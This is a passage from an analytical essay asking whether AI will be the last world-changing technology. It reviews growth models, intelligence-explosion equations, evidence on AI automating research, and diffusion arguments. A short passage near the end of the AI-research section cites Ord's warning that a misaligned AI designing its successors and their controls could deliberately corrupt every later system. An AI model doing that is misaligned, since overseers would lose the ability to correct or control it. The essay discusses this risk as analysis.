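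The estimated dates for the next growth mode are even less reliable. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause of the next mode. If AI is that cause, it follows hunting, farming and industry, and the pattern, taken literally, implies that it won't be the last. Hunting and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings of output, so a mode that doubled output every two weeks would give way after about four months to one that doubled it every couple of hours. In a comment under the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman similarly says that a series of ever-faster modes also ends in a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite.

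Hanson doesn't take the series that far, because he thinks growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades of the next mode. He isn't sure how many more modes would come first. But he assumes these limits rather than deriving them from the growth data, and they would end the series some time after AI, with room for other large changes in between.

### Continuous acceleration

Growth has clearly been fastest in the last two centuries, but Holden Karnofsky notes in *A note on historical economic growth* that continuous acceleration could explain this as well as a new mode of growth could. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginnings of agriculture until the twentieth century. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, and that one farmer's use of a better plough design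 doesn't stop other farmers from using it. Better ploughs then help feed more people, who have more ideas.

Roodman illustrates this feedback with an example that has four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models don't produce this result because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however much a society can spend on research.

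The growth rate *g* depends on output *y* through *g* = *s* × *y*ᴮ, where *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, as Kremer found, each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next ones take 20, 10, 5 and so on. These times add up to 80 years, at which point output becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. Any *B* above 0 makes output infinite in a finite time. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

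The date of the best-known forecast of this kind has just passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates and found that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The equation fit the actual population well until about 1993. By then the growth it required was unrealistic: to keep up with the equation, the population would have needed a doubling time of five years in 2016 and of only six months in late 2025, as Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Population growth had peaked in 1968, because people chose to have fewer children.

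Roodman applied the idea to output instead of population, using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could delay or speed up all later growth. Nearly every simulated future reached infinite output, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He had hoped the shocks would make this outcome only a possibility.

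He does not believe that output will become infinite. The equations ignore the time new inventions take to spread, and that delay alone would prevent it. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops working at some point as output rises, and that the world economy is unstable. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as a change to a new regime. Neither interpretation implies that AI will be the last large technology. On the hyperbolic view, growth follows one long curve rather than a series of modes. Farming and steam are small bumps on that curve, and AI could be another.

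### How good is the evidence?

The early figures are very unreliable. Because most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, economists estimate early output mainly from population. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson relied on much of the same material, so his data and Kremer's do not provide two independent tests of a growth curve.

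Garfinkel concludes that the figures give almost no support to a long hyperbolic trend. A single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains them at least as well, and the best-supported datasets, including recent archaeological ones, if anything conflict slightly with Kremer's claim. He also finds that, with newer data for one important quantity, Kremer's model might not predict hyperbolic growth at all.

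A long reply under the essay concedes much of this. If the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times could disappear, and the real error might be larger. But the reply defends continuous acceleration as the simpler theory. It argues that three separate exponentials should fit better because they have more adjustable parameters, but they fit badly after 1500, when the data are best. Roodman adds that Garfinkel mostly argues against *B* = 1, whereas a singularity requires only that *B* be above 0.

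This is a fair correction, but Roodman's own results give Garfinkel some support. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in over 90% of the paths that his model generated from earlier data. Since 1990 it has been lower than the model predicts. So a model without breaks underestimates output in the nineteenth century, when most people would place a break. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are over.

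The slowdown is the more serious problem for extending either curve to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, after a long rise. In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because extra output led to more people, and that link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI might replace that link if machines could do research and firms could use extra output to build more machines. But this would be a new mechanism, so ancient population estimates can't show whether it would work.

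### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in recent American data. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Whether cheap computing can cause this depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the elasticity between computing and everything else is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the economy increasingly grows at computing's pace. If it is below 1, that share shrinks. For example, a barber with free booking software still has to cut each customer's hair, and in an economy made up of such businesses, better software would eventually stop adding to growth.

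Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, computing that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, but nearly all income went to the owners of capital. He then looked for six signs that the real economy was moving in this direction.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Time left on current trends |
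| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear: close to 1 | – |
| Faster productivity growth | No: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes: up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No: slowly falling or flat | – |
| Rising share of computing and other information capital | Yes, but slowly | More than 100 years |
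| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | No | – |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper, which would raise overall growth. They were doing the opposite, but the effect was only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near", and in the version published in 2021 he also puts it no earlier than 2100, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*.

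These tests are better evidence about the present than anything from 10,000 BC, and economists can repeat them as new figures come in. They are much weaker as forecasts. Nordhaus estimated a hundred years by extending slow trends, but the theory he was testing predicts that those trends will accelerate. The data also end by 2015, so they describe an economy in which computers could do only a small part of human work. Nordhaus says the elasticity need not stay constant. If AI systems learned to do most jobs, the elasticity could rise quickly, and no one could have predicted that rise from a century of data on calculators and databases.

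Advance warning matters for existential risk because governments would need time to work out how to control the technology behind the growth. Nordhaus expects plenty of warning, but Hanson's projection allows very little. In his example, a new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### The limits to growth

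Economic growth can't continue even at its present rate for very long by historical standards. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰ in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, because nothing moves faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

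Some readers objected that value doesn't have to come from matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, so creativity might raise the quality of life without limit. Karnofsky responded in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Nordhaus makes the related point that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about 10¹³-fold since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Even that gain is smaller than a 10⁷⁰-fold rise by a factor of 10⁵⁷. And if growth in value is to mean anything, a 10⁷⁰-fold rise means that people would value a minuscule fraction of their income as much as everything the world produces now. It is hard to think of any song, drug or experience that could be worth so much more than what we have. The exact limit is debatable, but growth at 2% a year for 8,000 years seems impossible.

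Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. At one doubling every two weeks, output would grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ in about nine years. Growth would have to slow well before then, because even light could reach only the nearest stars in nine years.

So growth must slow at some point, and there may be only a finite number of technologies large enough to speed it up. If so, one of them will be the last. But the same argument applied in 1800, when it would have been wrong to conclude that the steam engine was the last big invention. At today's growth rate, the limit is still thousands of years away. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 24 general-purpose technologies arrived over roughly 10,000 years, and at that average pace there would be time for nearly twenty more.

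Growth can also end while there are still things left to invent. When Roodman added natural resources to his model, the economy grew explosively, used them up and collapsed, with no shortage of possible inventions. An economy that had stopped growing could still produce important inventions, such as a vaccine that ended a disease or a weapon that let one state dominate the rest.

For AI to be the last world-changing technology because it leaves nothing large to invent, it would also have to make all the remaining large inventions soon. The record of economic growth can't show that it would, because people did the inventing behind every past speed-up, whether sudden or gradual.

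## Testing whether AI can take over invention

On the handover reading, machines will take over invention from people. For this to happen, AI systems would have to do research at least as well as people in every field that matters, with little human help. This wouldn't require an intelligence explosion. But if machines take over AI research and progress then speeds up, they may take over other fields within a few years. If progress doesn't speed up, people could keep an important part in invention for decades.

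### The feedback loop

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models of the loop to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, it becomes:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*¹⁻ᵇ × *R*ᵏ

*S* is the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and *R* is research effort. The left side is the speed at which *S* improves. The exponent *k* is the return to effort. If *k* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to *S* every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

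Suppose *b* is 1 and a team of people doubles *S* in the first year. If the team stays the same size, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four, so a company that wants to double *S* every year has to keep hiring.

AI researchers change this, because better software lets the same chips run more of them, or better ones. If *R* grows in proportion to *S*, the right side of the equation becomes *S*¹⁺ᵏ⁻ᵇ, apart from a constant. Dividing by *S* gives the growth rate, *S*ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which rises with *S* only if *k* is greater than *b*. The table shows what happens when *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

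| *k* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | *S* becomes infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

With *k* at 1.2, the doublings take 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on, and the total never exceeds about 7.7 years. The equation therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, so, as with Roodman's curve for world output, something outside the equation has to stop the process first. With *k* at 0.7, progress slows but never stops, unlike in Chalmers's example, where the gains level off at a total of 21%. Even at this slower pace, the software doubles ten times in 30 years, which makes it about a thousand times better.

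Machines could do all the AI research in any of these cases, so handover doesn't depend on whether *k* is greater than *b*. But how much warning people get before superintelligence may well depend on it.

### Estimates of the ratio

The important quantity is the ratio of *k* to *b*, which we can estimate roughly from history. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, *S*⁻ᵇ × *R*ᵏ must stay constant, so *k*/*b* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, the ratio would be 2.

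The best-known recent estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a ratio below 1.

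Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and Bengio, average across the three subfields to get a *k* of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing needed to train a model. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the doublings continued in this way, progress would become infinite about two months later.

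The value of *k* in this calculation looks too high. A *k* of 1.4 means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord takes *k* to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The estimate is probably too high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers. As Chan and colleagues point out, some of the gains credited to researchers may therefore have come from the extra chips. If 30% of the measured gains came from chips, the ratio would fall from about 1.4 to just under 1, and the calculation would no longer produce an explosion.

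Other errors would make the estimates of this ratio too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a very different figure, arguing that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, but he sees diminishing returns at every step. At OpenAI, for example, researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

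Naam's second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), extends the argument to many AI systems working in parallel. The experiments he reviews suggest that using more agents solves many problems sooner but only slightly raises the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that even that small gain may stop. If self-improvement needs repeated conceptual breakthroughs, as he expects, a billion copies of today's models might not provide them.

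The OpenAI figures are good evidence that token use is a poor measure of research effort. They are weaker evidence about *k*, because the supply of chips also limits how many experiments a researcher can run, and AI could improve each experiment without increasing the number of experiments. Naam calls his calibration tentative. The estimates are so far apart, and so much of the useful data is held inside companies, that the ratio could easily be above or below 1.

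### Weak links, chips and calendar time

The equation also treats research as a single activity. In later work, Jones and several co-authors describe it as many tasks that must all be done, so the slowest ones, the "weak links", limit the pace of the whole. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, one task after another. Even if AI does 90 days' worth instantly, the project still takes ten days, which is ten times as fast as before. If AI does 99 days' worth, the project is a hundred times as fast. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate.

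Computer engineers call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law. *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic then gave part of the reviewing to Claude, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. So a weak link can be temporary. Nobody knows how many are permanent, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

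Computing power is a different kind of weak link, because greater intelligence can't quickly produce more chips. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the second figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction. But these researchers would need chips to test their ideas, in addition to the chips needed to run them.

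Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how large the tests have to be. An analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which Chan and colleagues cite, suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, the limit matters much less. Developers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, but some ideas work only at a large scale.

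Ord emphasises the constraint of time. The equation lets progress compound continuously, but in practice an AI system has to finish an improvement before the improved system can start on the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. If it can't fall below a month, there are at most twelve rounds in a year, each with a finite gain, so *S* can't become infinite however large the gains are. *S* can become infinite only if the generation time falls quickly to zero.

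In the example with *k* at 1.2, this might start to matter after ten doublings. By the equation, the next one would then take three months, about as long as a large training run takes today. After fifty doublings, the next would take less than nine hours. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the acceleration would end after the tenth, and *S* would then grow 16-fold a year. Ord finds a similar path plausible, in which progress accelerates while AI replaces slow human work, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off near some limit.

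Developers might shorten the loop by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools that surround it, already take seconds. Ord expects gains from those loops to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. So the time each loop takes is a strong argument against literally infinite improvement, but a fairly weak one against a few years of very rapid change, which is all most people who worry about an explosion have in mind.

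### Mathematics

Mathematics is one of the fields where AI has advanced fastest. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems, enough for gold.

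Discovering something new is a harder test than solving contest problems, whose answers the organisers already know. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and keep improving the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. According to Google DeepMind, this was the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969, which needs 49.

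Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. People had to supply a program that scored each attempt, so AlphaEvolve could work only on problems whose answers a computer can grade.

These results count against the claim that AI can only repeat what people have already thought of. They are weaker evidence about invention in general, because mathematics is unusually well suited to machines. People had already stated the problems precisely. Nobody has to build anything or wait for an experiment, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. Chan and colleagues say recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on this kind of feedback, with models making many attempts and learning from the ones that worked. Ord thinks performance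 may level off in fields where no such check exists.

### AI research

AI research has some of these advantages. It happens almost entirely on computers, and many of its results are easy to score. But the tests take more time and money than checking a proof, and someone has to decide which of thousands of possible experiments are worth running.

According to Anthropic's own data, AI does most of the routine work there. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

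The company's experiments are more informative than its code counts. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

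Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestions won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

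AI has done worse on other tests. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Naam adds that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than people had expected from their coding benchmark results. One automated system did come up with research ideas, run the experiments and write a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says his group found limitations in the creativity and judgement of AI agents doing open-ended research, but he allows that developers might overcome them soon.

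The most important evidence about speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team measured progress with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain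 the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding too. The measured size of the speed-up also depends on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Useful benchmarks are running out, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

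Still, METR's finding counts against part of Naam's case. He wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support that view, but says the newer models inside Anthropic can't support it. A doubling is more than many people at METR expected, though it isn't runaway acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI must be helping researchers if the pace of progress has doubled. Capabilities depend on both software and chips, so if chips didn't speed up, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four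 to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also fits Naam's view that returns diminish steeply, since it takes ten times the work to double the pace. The equation also predicts an acceleration at this stage even if *k* is less than *b*, because research effort rises simply because AI is taking over a growing share of the work. That boost ends when there is no more work to take over, and from then on, whether progress keeps accelerating or slows depends on the ratio. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore strong evidence that AI can do much of the research, but much weaker evidence that an explosion will follow.

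AI can double the pace of research and still fall short on creativity and judgement. Anthropic argues that AI mostly advances through small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. A model that is excellent at the small steps but poor at the major ideas could speed up progress a great deal while still relying on people for those ideas. Good's claim requires machines to produce the major ideas as well. The mathematical results suggest that machines can produce new ideas, at least where a computer can quickly tell a good one from a bad one.

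Narayanan expects people to stay involved for another reason. He says many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people do the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify. This is the weak-links argument applied to jobs, and it is more convincing for companies with many customers and old systems to maintain than for a laboratory trying to raise its score on a known test.

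Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people chances to notice problems. Without it, machines would design their own successors and probably much of the technology for controlling them. Ord warns that a single AI system with the wrong aims could then deliberately corrupt every later one. The corrupted systems would fail Good's condition of docility even if each was a better inventor than any human.

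### Inventions that need physical tests

The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In 2025 it published the results of a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the lung capacity of patients on the highest dose rose by about 98 millilitres on average, while that of patients on a placebo fell by about 20. A trial this small and short can't establish that a drug is safe and effective, so larger, longer trials have to follow. A smarter AI might have found the drug sooner, but researchers would still have to wait just as long for patients' lungs to respond.

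Weak links limit the gains from AI here too. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test. If AI cut the design time to a day, the drug would still take just over eight years, about a third less than before. Anthropic makes the same point about its own technology, saying that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

But a delay for each invention doesn't limit the number of inventions in the same way. If AI designed a thousand promising drugs in a year, companies could test many of them at once, given enough patients, factories and money. After the first eight years, new drugs would arrive far more often than they do now. AI might also shorten the tests by predicting which drugs will fail or by designing trials that need fewer patients. Robots could do much of the laboratory work, and Anthropic expects this to happen soon after AI learns to improve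 itself. Testing would then delay handover in medicine without preventing it.

In most fields, testing an idea is harder than checking a proof but easier than running a drug trial. Engineers can simulate a bridge or a chip quite accurately because the physics is well understood, but nobody can yet simulate a whole human body. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulation all take time. Some of that delay is part of inventing, since nobody knows whether an invention works until the experiment ends. The rest is the time society takes to adopt inventions that already work.

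The delay is also shorter for some dangerous inventions than for the defences against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Vaccine makers also have to run years of trials to show that their vaccines are safe, and someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have no reason to run any.

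## Separating what AI can do from how fast society changes

After an invention works, it can take decades to spread through firms, institutions and daily life, a process economists call diffusion. The strongest case that AI is not a unique break in history depends on diffusion being slow. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so fast progress inside AI companies is not by itself evidence against their view.

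### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it affects society as earlier technologies did, through people and institutions that decide how to use it. A normal technology can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. Its effects can also be hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that the popularity of AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. They also recommend treating AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

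They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", because they think human ability depends less on biology than on knowledge and tools. Narayanan says a time traveller from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better. In his view AI is another such tool, so when it improves, the people using it become more capable too. If he is right, the comparison with the Neanderthals fails, because Neanderthals never used *Homo sapiens* as a tool.

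### From invention to use

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns them into products, and from diffusion, the spread of their use. In diffusion, individuals try the products first, then organisations and laws adapt much more slowly. In slides for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan uses software as the example and lists what limits the speed of each stage.

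| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability and the work of fitting a model to real tasks |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
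| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark score is evidence only about the first stage. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples given in Prospect. AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis often failed when hospitals used them. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Developers need experience from real use to make such products safe, but can't allow much real use until the products are safe.

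Accuracy alone doesn't show how hard an AI system will be to use in practice. Suppose two systems each complete 70 out of 100 tasks. If the first always succeeds at the same 70, a company can give it those and keep the other 30. If the second might fail at any task, someone has to check all 100. Narayanan's group found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

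### How factories electrified

Narayanan and Kapoor's model case is the electrification of factories. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as Buteau notes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Their share rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

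David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts. At first many owners kept the shafts and added electric motors, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came in the 1920s, when firms gave every machine its own motor. They no longer had to arrange machines around the shafts, so they could build single-storey factories and place machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

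Steam followed a similar course. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains in the 19th century came only after 1830 (cited in IMF, 2025).

The comparison with AI is only partly convincing, because reorganisation was not the only cause of the delay. Owners also kept their old factories because these still worked and replacing them didn't pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17. Then mass immigration from Europe ended and industrial wages rose sharply, which changed how firms hired and organised their workers. AI runs on computers and networks that most firms already have, which Anthropic (2025) gives as one reason for its rapid adoption. This mostly removes the delay from replacing buildings, but not the delay from retraining people and rewriting rules. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the forty-year delay.

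Most of the productivity gain from electrification came in a single decade at the end of the transition, so a forecast of slow change over forty years is compatible with very fast change in the last ten.

### Whether AI is last on this view

The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe doesn't fit any of the four meanings of "last". There is no handover, because people go on inventing with the help of machines. There is no completion, because they are "not claiming that AI progress—or human progress—will stop". They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, but not necessarily the same ones, so they aren't predicting lock-in. They don't predict destruction either, and they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its developers never intended, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

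But they limit how far ahead they look, and write "We do not know" about what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They also present their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. So they give reasons to think that AI won't be the last world-changing technology in the next few decades, but their argument doesn't rule out that a far more capable AI might be the last in 2090.

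### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it. If so, society has many chances to intervene after a model leaves the laboratory. A bank can refuse to let an AI system move money, and a regulator can keep one out of hospitals. They think people can control AI this way even without ensuring it has the right aims.

This argument doesn't cover misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can start using a new system the day it becomes available, even though a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around it. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

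One response is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get dangerous AI. Kapoor and Narayanan say this was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government trying to stop the spread would have to license models and restrict what researchers publish. If a technical breakthrough then made powerful models cheap to train, the defence would fail all at once, and society would have had little practice in coping.

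They prefer resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main example is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, the successful response was to pay people for reporting flaws, test software automatically and distribute fixes faster. Tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited greatly. For biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

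Whether AI is the last world-changing technology affects this choice. Kapoor and Narayanan object to emergency restrictions partly because AI "is not the last digital technology with powerful dual-use properties", meaning that both attackers and defenders can use it. Each later technology would prompt the same demand for restrictions, and the emergency powers would become permanent. If AI were the last, a single exceptional effort might be enough, and the case for that effort would be stronger.

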